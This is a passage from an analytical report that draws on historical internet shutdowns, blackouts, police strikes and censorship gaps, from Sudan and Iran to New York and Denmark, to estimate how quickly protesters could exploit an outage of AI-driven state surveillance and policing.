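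The protests continued regardless. Rydzak and colleagues found that only 18 of the uprising's 113 days passed without mass protest. Three of the four largest surges, on December 24, January 17 and February 12, came while social media was blocked or disrupted. With or without the block, a surge usually lasted about a day, followed by two or three days of rest and preparation. Protest also became steadily more concentrated in the capital, Khartoum, whose share of recorded events rose from 11 percent in December to 30.5 percent in March. Hassanpour found the opposite in Cairo, although he looked at a shorter period and at individual neighborhoods.

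Much of the discipline came from the Sudanese Professionals Association, an alliance of 17 unions that coordinated part of the protest in Khartoum. Riots were common in the first days but nearly disappeared once the peaceful campaign took hold. On April 6, huge crowds began a sit-in at the army's headquarters. The army overthrew Bashir five days later, and the protesters stayed to demand that the generals hand power to civilians. In late May, the association and its allies held a two-day general strike.

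On June 3, paramilitaries attacked the sit-in and killed more than 100 people, according to a doctors' group. The generals then cut the internet across the country, this time almost completely, though ordinary calls and text messages still worked. The association called for a new general strike, which started on Sunday, June 9, the first working day after a religious holiday. Banks and shops closed, and Khartoum's streets were nearly empty. Organizers suspended the strike after three days, as an Ethiopian mediator tried to restart talks.

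The opposition next planned a march for June 30, the 30th anniversary of the coup that had brought Bashir to power. Neighborhood groups called resistance committees spread the plan through text messages, leaflets, graffiti and home visits. They also held small local evening rallies, which let neighbors see how many others would come. On the day, at least tens of thousands marched in Khartoum and other cities, although they knew what the paramilitaries had done four weeks earlier. At least seven people died.

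On July 5 the generals and the opposition agreed to share power, and mobile internet returned four days later. The arrangement lasted until October 2021, when the army seized full control.

The strike took six days to form after the internet went off, and the march took 27. Both figures reflect more than the slowness of offline organizing. The holiday delayed the strike, and the organizers chose the date of the march for its meaning. But the strike would almost certainly have taken longer if the same unions had not held one 12 days earlier.

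### Bangladesh, July–August 2024

In Bangladesh, a shutdown coincided with a pause in the protests but did not end them. Students had been demonstrating since the beginning of July 2024 against quotas for government jobs. On the evening of July 18, as police killed more and more protesters, the government cut nearly all internet access. It declared a curfew the next night and sent in the army. On July 21, the Supreme Court abolished most of the quotas. The streets became much quieter, but the curfew, the killings and the court's ruling could each explain that just as well as the shutdown.

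Broadband partly returned on July 23 and mobile internet on July 28. Within a week, protesters had returned in larger numbers, now demanding that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. The government cut mobile internet again on August 4. The next day, vast crowds defied the curfew and marched into the capital, and Hasina fled the country. The United Nations human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in the protests.

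By the time the government cut the internet again, the organizers had announced the march. They had agreed on a demand and a destination during the week when the networks were working, so people already knew where to go.

### Iran, January 2026

Iran's shutdown was more thorough, and the outcome was much worse for the protesters. On December 28, 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the currency's collapse, and protests spread across the country within days. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, then called on Iranians to come out at 8 p.m. on January 8 and 9.

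*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs the shutdown from several independent sets of network measurements. The times below are in Iranian time.

| Time | What happened to the network |
|---|---|
| December 29 – January 7 | Local outages and slowdowns in Tehran and other cities, mostly in business districts, government areas and places prone to protest |
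| January 8, 3:12 p.m. | The main state carrier begins to withdraw routes for a newer addressing system that carries less than 1 percent of traffic |
| 8:00 p.m. | Ordinary traffic starts to fall sharply |
| 10:15 p.m. | Traffic is close to zero |
| 10:30 p.m. | The carrier disconnects from several foreign networks |
| January 18 | A little traffic returns, then drops back to almost nothing |
| January 24 | Another brief rise |
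| January 27, 1:30 a.m. | Many networks become reachable again, but most foreign sites stay blocked |

The collapse began at the time Pahlavi had set for the protest and took more than two hours. In the first phase, the government also cut its domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give favored users freer access. That must have deprived officials of some of their own communications and monitoring. When service returned, the authorities allowed only approved sites, and traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level. They cut the country off again on February 28, when American and Israeli strikes began.

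Huge crowds came out on January 8 and 9, after the internet went down. Security forces fired on them in many cities and killed thousands, most of them on those two nights. The government admitted to more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups put the number much higher. The mass protests had largely stopped within a few days, while the country was still offline. Access Now's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026) describes the blackout as a clear effort to hide grave abuses.

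The first crowds formed despite the shutdown because people already knew when to gather. The shutdown probably made it harder to organize another protest after the shootings. But people who had seen neighbors shot had reason enough to stay home, and nothing in the record separates the effect of the shutdown from that of the killing.

### Faster to spread and easier to stop

Iran's two uprisings allow a comparison between old and new ways of spreading news. In 1979, opponents of the Shah relied on sermons, leaflets, cassette tapes and the networks of the bazaar (Askari, 2026, *Digital protest can spread quickly, yet still be easy to stop*). News traveled slowly, but the Shah's police had no central point from which to shut it off. If they arrested a preacher or seized a box of tapes, other people would keep copying and sharing the rest.

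In 2026, a video could reach millions of people within minutes, but nearly all such traffic passed through a few points that the government controlled. During the shutdown, a person in Shiraz could see that her neighbors were protesting but could not easily learn whether people in Tehran or Mashhad were still out. Askari argues that the government only had to keep its opponents from knowing how many they were, without persuading anyone that it was popular. In the terms of the earlier models, it had to prevent common knowledge.

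The 1979 revolution against the Shah fits this argument. Keating writes in *How censorship can backfire* that its largest demonstrations took place during an information blackout. The movement had spent a year building offline networks, so it could manage without the news media.

But 1979 and 2026 differed in more than communications. The Shah's army eventually declared itself neutral, whereas the security forces in 2026 obeyed orders to shoot. Egypt and Sudan also show that a movement formed online can continue offline if its members have other ties, so Askari's argument applies best to movements whose members are connected only through the internet.

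### Why the findings conflict

The findings differ partly because researchers count different things. Schiller found more riots but no change in peaceful protests, while the World Bank post reports fewer protests. Both could be right, because an angry crowd can riot without a plan, while a march across a city requires people to agree on a time and a route.

Prior organization seems to matter more than anything people improvise after the cut. Egyptians could find one another at Friday prayers, and Sudanese through unions and resistance committees, none of which depended on phones. Churches played the same role in East Germany in 1989. A group that has met only in a chat room loses its meeting place when the internet is cut.

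The timing of the cut matters too. A cut made after people know when and where to meet, as in Egypt and Iran, comes too late to stop the first crowd. If the government acts earlier, while people are still arguing about what to do, it may prevent them from agreeing on a date, which might leave no protest for researchers to count.

What happens after a shutdown depends largely on the use of force. Egypt and Iran both cut nearly all communications, and large crowds still came out on a date people knew in advance. In Egypt, the police were exhausted by evening and the army would not shoot. In Iran, the forces kept shooting for two nights, and the movement was off the streets within days. Sudan's generals also killed many people during a blackout, but unions and neighborhood committees survived the massacre and could organize again.

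### How long offline organizing took

The table shows the time from when the government cut communications to the next mass protest or strike. For Bangladesh, the time starts at the first cut.

| Case | What people lost | Did they already have a date? | Time to mass action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, January 8, 2026 | Nearly all communications | Yes | same evening |
| Egypt, January 28, 2011 | Internet and mobile phones | Yes | about 12 hours |
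| Sudan, strike of June 9, 2019 | Internet | No, but they had held a strike 12 days earlier | 6 days |
| Bangladesh, August 5, 2024 | Internet, with a week of service in between | No | 18 days |
| Sudan, march of June 30, 2019 | Internet | No | 27 days |

Mass protests took less than a day to form when a date was already set, but otherwise took between one and four weeks, even with experienced organizers. Apps that pass messages directly between phones without the internet might shorten these times a little, but one such system, Anix, may need close to a day to reach 90 percent of its users, according to Schmidheiser and Radenkovic.

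In most AI outages the internet would still work, so people could organize faster than this. But a government that lost its automated censorship during unrest might cut the internet as a crude substitute. Opponents without a plan would then need weeks instead of days to mobilize, and most failures of a running service end much sooner than that. An outage as long as South Korea's after the data center fire would give them enough time, but a regime would probably restore its police systems sooner.

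Cutting the internet could also slow repair of the surveillance system. Engineers working from another city need a connection to the servers to roll back a faulty model, and cameras that send their images to a central computer for matching need a connection too. A government could keep these connections open if it had already built separate lines for them, but it might lock out its own engineers if it cut everything in a hurry.

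## What happens to protest when the power fails

A power failure can lead to protest in two ways. It spoils food and stops water pumps, which gives people a grievance against whoever runs the grid. It can also knock out streetlights, cameras and police computers, and this lapse in control gives people who were already angry a chance to act. Only the lapse in control resembles an outage of AI surveillance and policing, which wouldn't spoil food or stop water pumps.

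Timing helps tell these effects apart. Grievances build with each day without power and can outlast the blackout, while the lapse in control is probably greatest in the first hours, before the police adjust.

### Madagascar's power cuts as a grievance

For years before Madagascar's 2025 uprising, homes in its cities lost electricity and water for hours or days at a time, and most people kept quiet for fear of arrest, according to Global Voices' *Madagascar’s Gen Z-led revolt against power outages and water supply cuts* (2025). Young people then used social media to call for protests under the name Leo Délestage, meaning "fed up with power cuts". Thousands came out on September 25, and security forces fired tear gas and rubber bullets at them. The movement's Facebook page quickly gained more than 100,000 followers, according to Africanews' *How events unfolded in Madagascar* (2025).

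At least 22 people died in the first few days, according to the United Nations, though the authorities put the number at 12. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government on September 29. But protests continued almost daily, and a trade union alliance joined them, CIVICUS Monitor reports. The protesters soon demanded new leaders as well as water and power.

On October 11, an elite army unit called CAPSAT sided with the protesters (Good Authority, *Madagascar zipped from mass protests to a military coup*, 2025). Its soldiers had refused orders to fire on the crowds, according to le Grange's *Madagascar* (2025). The army seized power on October 14, and CAPSAT's colonel became president on October 17. A mutiny by the same unit had brought Rajoelina to power in 2009 (CIVICUS Lens, *Madagascar’s Gen Z uprising leads to uncertain future*, 2025).

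The army defected 16 days after the first protest, about as long as it took Leipzig's marches to grow too large for the police to control. Throughout, the police could still watch and shoot protesters. People overcame their fear because of the power cuts, but the government fell when it did because soldiers changed sides. The cuts were intermittent, so people could still charge their phones and organize online.

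### Looting in New York, calm in Spain and Portugal

New York's 1977 blackout is the best-known example of people exploiting a lapse in control. The power failed at about 9:30 p.m. on July 13 and stayed off for 25 hours, according to Gothamist's *40 Years Later, Remembering The Infamous Blackout Of 1977* (2017). The Village Voice's *The Night the Lights Went Out on Broadway* describes reports of looting within minutes of the failure. Looters ransacked 1,600 stores, and arsonists set more than 1,000 fires, according to Time's *Why the 1977 Blackout Was One of New York’s Darkest Hours*.

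The police could still make mass arrests. They arrested 3,777 people in 24 hours, according to a newspaper report from that week, *Saturday, July 16, 1977* (1977), though later accounts put the total as high as 4,500. During the riots of the 1960s, they had instead tried to contain the trouble by cordoning off areas.

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025, and had no comparable wave of looting. Trains stopped, traffic lights went out and mobile phone service failed in many places. People walked home or gathered around battery-powered radios, and Spain sent out 30,000 police officers. Most of Portugal had electricity again by midnight and nearly all of Spain by the next morning.

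The time of day may account for part of the difference. The Iberian blackout began at midday, with staff in the shops, whereas most of New York's stores had closed for the night when the 1977 blackout began. But darkness alone does not produce looting. When New York lost power on the night of November 9, 1965, police made only five arrests for looting. That blackout began at about 5:30 p.m., when many shopkeepers were still at work. By 1977 the city was also poorer and had recently laid off thousands of police officers.

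A comparison within New York avoids some of these complications, because the neighborhoods lost power on the same hot night. *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City* (Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues, 1987) found more looting where unemployment, violent crime and burglary were worse, and where residents had a negative attitude toward the police. The same lapse in control therefore had very different effects depending on how people lived before it. Jalil Muhammad, who was about 13 at the time and eager to join in, later recalled, "You see things and you want it, and this is the opportunity" (Gothamist, *Remembering NYC's 1977 blackout, 46 years later*, 2023).

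Some radicals saw the looting as political. Fifth Estate's *New York, New York* (1977) likened it to the storming of the Bastille and argued that the blackout had exposed the state's complete impotence. The link between looting and hostility to the police gives this view some support, but the police made thousands of arrests in a day, which is hard to reconcile with impotence.

Looting also requires much less of people than protest. A looter gets a television that night and keeps it even if everyone else goes home. Looters need each other only to keep the police busy, while a protester gains little unless many others come and the government gives way. New York's looters could start within minutes because they had nothing to agree on first and everybody could see that the lights were out. The blackout is therefore good evidence of how short notice time can be when everyone can see the failure,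 but weak evidence about mobilization time.

### Venezuela, March 2019

When a long blackout hit Venezuela, opponents of its authoritarian government were already in the streets. Juan Guaidó, the head of the National Assembly, had declared himself interim president on January 23, and dozens of countries had recognized him. *Autocrats in crisis mode* (Morales-Arilla, 2025) reports that on the betting site PredictIt, the implied chance that President Nicolás Maduro would still be in office at the end of the year fell from 80 percent on January 10 to 35 percent by the end of the month. If a lapse in control could tip a country into revolution, conditions in Venezuela were favorable for it.

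The power failed across Venezuela on Thursday, March 7, 2019, and the blackout lasted more than 100 hours, according to *Reporte sobre la represión en Venezuela* (Romero and Himiob Santomé, 2019), a report by the human rights group Foro Penal. Mobile phones, landlines and data connections failed too. The country was still largely offline after 68 hours, according to NetBlocks' *Slow recovery as Venezuela power outage approaches 4th day* (2019). Nobody has published how many of the government's street cameras kept working, but any without batteries or a generator would have stopped.

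Guaidó had called for large protests on Saturday, March 9. At 11:40 that morning, just as power was returning to parts of the country, a new outage took 96 percent of the telecommunications network offline, according to NetBlocks' *Second national power outage detected across Venezuela* (2019). Protesters came despite the outage and a ban on rallies in the center of Caracas. The subway was not running, and police, National Guard and soldiers were blocking the roads, the public radio station WRVO reported.

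In one place, demonstrators pushed against riot police shields until the officers pulled back. Elsewhere, police lines kept people from reaching the rally, and the loss of communications added to the confusion, according to WHYY's *More blackouts hit Venezuela as opposition, government rally*. Police also used tear gas. Guaidó told the crowd he would tour the country to bring people to the capital for another big protest, and he urged state employees to join a series of strikes, according to El Cronista's *Venezuela en medio del apagón más largo de la historia del país*. Two days into the longest blackout in Venezuela's history, the opposition was still planning a campaign that would take weeks.

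The government's human forces kept making arrests. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR 2019) reports that Foro Penal counted 131 arbitrary arrests between March 8 and March 13, and that four people died during protests in the state of Lara. Those six days account for more than half of the 237 political arrests that Foro Penal recorded in March. Arrests peaked on March 10 and March 31, when people protested over electricity and water.

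Armed civilians called *colectivos* were a fallback force that could work without cameras, software or electricity. They rode through parts of Caracas on motorcycles to intimidate people. On March 12, armed civilians burst into an apartment building and beat residents who were demanding power and water.

Looting was widespread in Maracaibo, the country's second-largest city, according to UNHCR's *Fact Sheet Venezuela* (2019). Foro Penal leaves arrested looters out of its political count. A second large blackout began on March 25, affected about 90 percent of the country and continued on and off for days. The army stayed loyal, and Maduro kept power.

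### When the Venezuelan protests increased

Morales-Arilla's study helps to separate grievance from lapse in control, because it tracks protests week by week in places that the blackout hit to different degrees. It measures each municipality's exposure by how far its night-time light, seen from a satellite, fell during the five days of the first blackout compared with the five days before. It then compares weekly protest counts between September 2018 and July 2019 in municipalities with more and less exposure, before and after the blackout. In simplified form, the model is

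weekly protests = a × (exposure × after) + b × (support × after) + c × (exposure × support × after) + controls,

where "after" is 1 once the blackouts have begun and 0 before, and support is the local vote for Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, in 2012. The controls remove lasting differences between municipalities and changes that affected the whole country in a given week.

With exposure and support measured in standard deviations, a is about 0.15 and c about −0.85. In a municipality with average support for Chávez, an extra standard deviation of exposure is associated with about 0.15 more protests a week, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Where support was one standard deviation below average, it is associated with about one more protest a week (0.15 + 0.85). The estimate of c is significant only at the 10 percent level.

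The gap between opposition and pro-government areas appeared mainly between the fourth and ninth weeks after the blackout, not during it. At the start of April, the government introduced a schedule of power cuts that exempted Caracas. Outside the capital, areas that had suffered more in the blackout were more likely to be on the schedule, except where support for the government was strong. Deaths from repression in the harder-hit opposition areas also rose in April rather than immediately. Both patterns are better explained by a grievance that grew as the cuts continued than by a brief chance to act while the blackout hampered the police.

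However, the study could have missed an early surge. Its protest counts come from news reports and social media, which would have missed many events while almost the whole country was offline. The study also leaves out Caracas, where the rally of March 9 took place. And if protest had jumped everywhere at once, the controls for nationwide changes would have removed the jump from the results. So the study gives stronger evidence that grievances produced protest in April than it does that the lapse in control produced none in March.

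The government's choice of where to cut the power is also relevant to the order of repairs. According to Morales-Arilla's theory, a ruler in a severe crisis protects supporters from the losses so that they don't join the opposition's protests. After an AI outage, a government would instead want to restore surveillance first in the districts most likely to rise against it.

### Cuba's repeated collapses

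Cuba's national grid has collapsed many times since October 18, 2024, when a failure at its largest power plant left the whole island without electricity. Restoring the grid after the October failure took about four days, and people in several Havana neighborhoods banged pots and blocked streets. President Miguel Díaz-Canel appeared on television in military uniform and warned that the authorities would not tolerate disorder.

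The collapses became more frequent after the United States cut off fuel supplies in January 2026. By September 18, the grid had failed at least six times that year, according to CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026).

Cuba's national grid collapsed at 12:17 p.m. on Monday, July 6, 2026, and most of the country was still without power the next morning, according to Vasquez (2026) in *Cuba Faces Prolonged Blackout Nearly 24 Hours After National Grid Collapse*. By Tuesday evening, about 30 hours after the collapse, scattered protests had broken out across Havana, with people banging pots and shouting "turn on the lights", according to CNA's *Protests break out in Havana as Cuba struggles to restore electricity* (2026).

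Ortiz (2026) reports in *Power Outages and Hunger Fuel Havana's Unyielding Protests Against the Regime* that some of the crowds also chanted "Freedom!" and "Down with the dictatorship!", and that families came out despite a police crackdown. Ortiz writes for CubaHeadlines, an outlet hostile to the government. By then, parts of the country had been without power for more than 72 hours, longer than the national collapse, because local cuts had started earlier.

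Banging pots suits a blackout. People can do it from a doorway or balcony, and in the dark the police cannot easily see who is doing it. The whole street hears it at once, so it creates common knowledge even where the phones are dead. But the noise does not carry to the next town, which may be one reason the protests stayed scattered.

Cuban cell towers have batteries that last only a few hours, so phone and internet service fades in a long blackout. Videos of protests continued to appear on social media, so some people could still get online. As in Venezuela, there is no public record of how many surveillance cameras went down.

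The government can often end a protest over electricity by restoring power to one district. In November 2026, residents of Calabazar, on the edge of Havana, protested after more than a week without power and set fire to a bridge. The power came back soon afterward, and Communist Party officials and Interior Ministry forces arrived to calm people (Salinas 2026, *Residents of Calabazar, Boyeros Take to Streets After Prolonged Power Outage*). On December 1, residents of Palma Soriano, in the east, gathered outside the municipal government to demand electricity (Navarro 2026, *Power Outage Sparks Protest Outside Municipal Government in Palma Soriano*).

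In an AI coercion outage, a government would have no such concession to make. Getting the cameras working again would make protest more dangerous, but it would not give protesters a reason to go home satisfied.

### The power cut during the Caracas raid

When American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026, part of the city lost power. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and that former officials and security experts saw signs of a cyberattack. But the Pentagon had not confirmed a cyberattack when CyberScoop published *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026), which describes bullet holes, destroyed equipment and other damage at three or more substations. Experts who reviewed the images thought this damage alone could have caused the outages.

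Accounts of how far the blackout spread also conflict. Unnamed American officials told The New York Times that most of Caracas lost power for only a few minutes, but that some neighborhoods near the base where Maduro was seized lost it for three days, according to Ars Technica's *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (2026). Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate, told CyberScoop that very few areas lost power, and that some of them had it back within minutes and others within a couple of hours.

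The raid therefore doesn't test whether a blackout helps people protest, because it happened at night, during an attack, when most residents had good reason to stay indoors. It does show that a lapse far too short for a crowd to form may be long enough for soldiers who have rehearsed for months to carry out an operation. Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, suggested to CyberScoop that physical damage might have kept Venezuelan engineers from restoring power quickly. This fits the restoration records of computer systems, where replacing burned equipment took much longer than rolling back faulty software.

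### What a blackout takes away from protesters

Evidence from blackouts is hard to apply to an AI outage, mainly because a blackout disrupts protesters' lives as well as the government's systems. In Venezuela, people could not call one another, and shops could not take card payments. Water pumps also stopped, and people who spend the day looking for water have little time to march. Some people on the outskirts of Caracas collected water from streams and storm drains, according to IACHR.

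The blackout also hindered strikes. The government suspended work and school from March 11, two days after Guaidó had called for strikes. Employees who stayed home were then following government instructions, so nobody could tell who was on strike. Iran's power workers had avoided much of this disruption in 1978 by cutting Tehran's electricity only in the evening.

Venezuela's blackout lasted more than 100 hours (the restoration time in the earlier inequality), and people noticed it at once, so notice time was close to zero. Yet the protests did not outgrow the forces against them. With working phones and a running subway, Guaidó's supporters might have gathered much faster, as Egyptians and Bangladeshis did when they already had a date and a destination. The blackout therefore does not show that an AI outage of 100 hours would also be too short.

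But a blackout also helps protest in two ways that an AI outage would not. Everyone notices it at the same moment, and it gives people a new grievance. Some differences between the two would make protest easier in an AI outage and others would make it harder, so the length of a blackout is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the length of AI outage that protesters would need.

A power failure may not cause much of an AI outage. Data centers and police headquarters usually have generators and most homes do not, so in a long blackout protesters' phones could go dead well before the facial recognition servers.

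## Whether people notice that monitoring has stopped

Police software may fail without any visible sign, unlike a power cut, which everyone in a city notices at once. If face matching stops, the cameras look the same as before. If a program that scores people as threats stops, few of those people are likely to notice, because few knew they had a score. A failure of automated censorship is easier to spot, because banned posts stay up where anyone can read them.

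Some signs of failure also tell people more than others. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the system is down, and she then sees n signs of failure. If these signs always appear during a failure, and appear with probability q on a normal day, then

odds of a failure = earlier odds × (1 ÷ q)ⁿ.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a working censor removes 95 percent of banned posts within minutes, so q is 0.05. Two surviving posts would raise her estimate of the chance of a failure from 1 percent to about 80 percent. Now suppose the police normally trace 20 percent of the people who attend an illegal meeting. Each acquaintance who attends one and hears nothing from the police is a sign with a q of 0.8, and she would need to know of 21 such people before she thought a failure more likely than not. She would also have to wait, since the police may take days to visit someone.

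The formula treats each sign as independent, which can overstate the evidence that monitoring has stopped. For example, two posts that use the same new slang word could both get past a censor that is working normally.

Successful surveillance also leaves people fewer signs that it has stopped. When fear of cameras keeps people from organizing at all, as Bencherif describes in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, their neighbors have few chances to learn that the police no longer trace those who attend illegal meetings.

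### A year without patrols in Kansas City

The best-known test of whether people notice a change in policing took place in Kansas City, Missouri, from October 1972 to September 1973. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes how the police department varied its patrols in 15 beats with about 148,000 residents. A computer sorted the beats into five groups of three, matched on crime, income, ethnic makeup and calls for help. In each group, one beat kept its usual single patrol car, another had two to three times as much patrol, and in the third, officers stopped patrolling and came only when called.

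Researchers surveyed about 1,200 households before the experiment and again at the end, asking among other things how much time the neighborhood's officers spent patrolling in cars. The answers did not differ significantly between the three kinds of beat, and neither did those from a survey of 110 businesses. Kelling and colleagues found significant differences in 40 of the experiment's 648 comparisons, which included crime and fear of crime. That is about 6 percent, compared with the 5 percent or so that chance alone would produce.

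Residents had little to notice. Normal patrol meant one car for about 10,000 people, and observers who rode along found that officers spent only about 14 percent of their working time driving around watching for trouble. Officers also answered calls as quickly as before, so people who phoned the police had no reason to suspect a change.

The finding has weaknesses. A first attempt at the experiment in July 1972 broke down within weeks because there were too few officers and they were violating the guidelines. Critics have argued that officers also departed from the design during the main experiment, in the beats that were supposed to go unpatrolled. If officers drove through those beats anyway, residents had even less to notice. Because of this problem, Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, reanalyzed the crime records using only the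 beats with extra patrol and those with normal patrol. They found signs that patrol reduced crime modestly, so some offenders may have noticed the difference in patrol even though residents did not.

Most people in Kansas City had no particular reason to find out how often the police drove by. A regime's opponents would try much harder to find out whether monitoring had stopped, but an outage of AI surveillance would be less visible than a missing patrol car.

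### How long fear outlasts enforcement

In 1990, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in police presence or penalties aimed at a particular offense or place. Offending fell at first in 15 of them. In most of the longer crackdowns, the effect began to fade, sometimes while the extra police were still there. A likely reason is that people had overestimated the risk and gradually learned what it really was.

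The same slow learning helps the police after they leave. In the five studies with data from after the crackdown, offending stayed lower well after it ended. In two of them, the effect lasted longer than the crackdown. Sherman called this residual deterrence, and suggested that police could exploit it with short crackdowns that moved from one target to another.

Five cases cannot show how long residual deterrence would last after years of AI surveillance. It might last much longer than it did after those crackdowns, because people find out that a risk has fallen by taking it. People who regularly drive drunk soon discover that the checkpoints have gone, but someone who has avoided protests for ten years for fear of prison won't find out that monitoring has stopped by staying away for another week.

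Habit can keep people obedient too. *General Prevention* (Andenaes, 1952) gives the example of householders in an occupied city during wartime. They had no respect for the occupier's blackout rules, but they covered their windows each night for fear of punishment, and eventually did so almost without thinking. Similarly, people who have avoided certain words in their messages for years may keep avoiding them while monitoring is down.

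Andenaes also describes how a hidden lapse can become known. Boys in Norway discovered that a military arsenal was badly guarded and told their friends how easy it was to steal from. The friends tried it, succeeded and told others. The thefts continued for a fairly long time, until two boys shot and killed a watchman and the police recovered truckloads of stolen goods. Each boy could check the rumor for himself at what seemed a small risk, whereas a dissident who checks whether the cameras are working risks much more.

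### Montreal and Denmark without police

When everyone knows that the police have gone, some people commit crimes within hours. On October 7, 1969, Montreal's 3,800 police officers walked out over pay. Time reported that the 8 a.m. shift went to an arena to discuss tactics, and that the first bank robbery had taken place by 11:20 a.m. Shops began to close at noon. There were more than 450 break-ins and seven bank robberies that day, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)*, although Time counted six robberies.

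A political crowd took longer to form. In the early evening, about ten hours after the shift failed to appear, taxi drivers led a march on a limousine company with a monopoly on service to the airport. Students, separatists and members of a motorcycle club joined them, and the crowd grew to as many as 800. About 25 provincial police officers tried to protect the company's garage but had to retreat, and one of them died in the shooting there. The crowd then moved downtown and looted shops and hotels.

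The provincial government called in soldiers and passed a law ordering the police back to work. The police returned soon after midnight, about 16 hours after the walkout. The taxi drivers were able to use such a short lapse because they already had an organization, a grievance and a target. Most other people took no part, and according to Time, the worst that ordinary citizens did was run red lights.

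Denmark's police were absent for much longer. On September 19, 1944, the German occupiers arrested the force, deported about 2,000 officers and announced on the radio what they had done. The remaining officers went into hiding. Normal police work resumed on May 13, 1945, according to Statistics Denmark.

Theft rose within days when German-occupied Denmark lost its police. Trolle (1945), in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"), describes the period as seen from the Copenhagen prosecutor's office. In the first days, people reported about 110 burglaries and 50 bicycle thefts a day to the police headquarters, which the Germans had occupied, compared with an average of about 110 thefts of all kinds a day in 1943. Trolle thought the true number was at least twice what people reported, since many Danes would not go to the Germans. Insurers told him that daily claims immediately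 rose to three times the 1943 level, then fell to about twice that level within three or four weeks.

Robbery took longer to peak. Copenhagen had about 40 reported robberies in the first half of November and 60 in the second half, compared with 116 in all of 1943. An unarmed guard force had been working in the city since October 25, with about 30 people on duty at a time. Andenaes suggests that established criminals exploit such a lapse first, and that others follow when they see crimes go unpunished. If so, some people waited for proof even after the occupiers had announced the lapse by radio.

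The absence of police in Denmark was public knowledge and lasted nearly eight months, but embezzlement and fraud do not seem to have increased much, according to Andenaes. He notes that the culprit in such cases is generally known. An embezzler could therefore expect the police to identify him easily once they returned. Protesters whose faces are on stored video would be in much the same position. The evidence is thin, though, because victims had less reason to report a fraud when nobody could investigate it.

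### Gaps in censorship

In early 2021, Chinese internet users could briefly talk without censorship on Clubhouse, an American app for live group conversations that the authorities had not yet blocked. Mainland users joined in large numbers at the start of February. Thousands listened as Han Chinese, Uyghurs, Taiwanese and Hong Kongers discussed the detention camps in Xinjiang and the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The authorities blocked the app on the evening of February 8, about a week after the rush began.

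News of the gap spread within days, even though new users needed an iPhone, an invitation and an Apple account registered outside mainland China. Many expected the app to be blocked soon, so they had a reason to hurry. Each chat room also showed how many others were listening. But users did not march, and some worried that the authorities were recording them. The gap was in one foreign app, and the rest of the censorship system still worked.

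People may also ignore a gap that stays open much longer. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, describes an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang gave some of the students 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone changed little. Nearly half of the students who received it never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

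Students did respond when Chen and Yang also gave them a reason to look. For four months, the researchers rewarded some of them for answering quiz questions about articles on a blocked news site. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed. They passed only a little of what they learned on to their roommates. This suggests that if a small group notices a gap in monitoring, the news may not spread far by itself.

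An outage of AI censorship on Chinese platforms would probably be easier to notice than the gap in either case. Chen and Yang's students had to visit an unfamiliar website, whereas posts that escaped censorship would appear in feeds people already read every day. However, users can notice the failure this way only if someone writes a forbidden post. It might go unnoticed until morning on a quiet night, when few people try, but users might suspect an outage within the hour during unrest, when thousands try every minute.

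How strongly a surviving post suggests that censorship has failed would also depend on its subject. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left up much harsh criticism of the government and concentrated on removing posts that might lead people to act together. A call to meet in a particular square that stays up for an hour is therefore much stronger evidence of a failure than an insult to an official that stays up all day, which censors might have allowed anyway.

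### A live broadcast in Romania

On December 21, 1989, millions of Romanians saw a sign of the regime's weakness at the same moment, as state television showed a mass rally in Bucharest live. Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had called the rally to show that the capital supported him. Protest had broken out in the city of Timișoara five days earlier, and troops had fired on the crowds.

Soon after Ceaușescu began to speak, at about 12:30 p.m., shouts and screams came from the crowd. He stopped, looked confused and raised a hand to quiet them. The broadcast then cut away for about three minutes. When it returned, he promised higher wages and pensions. What first disturbed the crowd is still disputed, but viewers across the country had seen him falter and knew that others had too.

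People gathered in central Bucharest that afternoon. Security forces shot dozens of them dead overnight, but much larger crowds marched in the morning and the army stopped defending the regime. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter shortly after noon on December 22, about 24 hours after the interruption.

In this case, people learned within minutes that others were willing to defy Ceaușescu, but they did not learn that his secret police had stopped working. Many had also heard about Timișoara from foreign radio stations, so the broadcast confirmed news they already half believed. An announcement that the cameras had failed would not have told them that others were willing to defy him.

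### Detecting a network failure from abroad

When a government cuts the internet, people in other countries can detect it within minutes or hours. IODA, an academic monitoring project, records the updates that networks constantly exchange about which addresses they can reach. It also sends small test messages to addresses across a country and counts the replies. The technology companies Cloudflare and Kentik measure traffic, and volunteers for the nonprofit OONI run tests from inside the country.

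Iran showed in June 2025 that a government can mislead some internet monitors. During the war with Israel, it restricted the internet for about two weeks but let its networks go on announcing their routes as usual, so the country still looked connected to anyone who checked only the routes. According to Aceto and colleagues, filters at the national gateway returned false addresses for blocked websites, let through only approved types of traffic and inspected data to block foreign services. International traffic fell by about 90 percent, which anyone measuring traffic could see.

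National totals can also miss small cuts. Most evidence of Iran's local cuts before the nationwide shutdown of January 2026 came from people in the affected areas.

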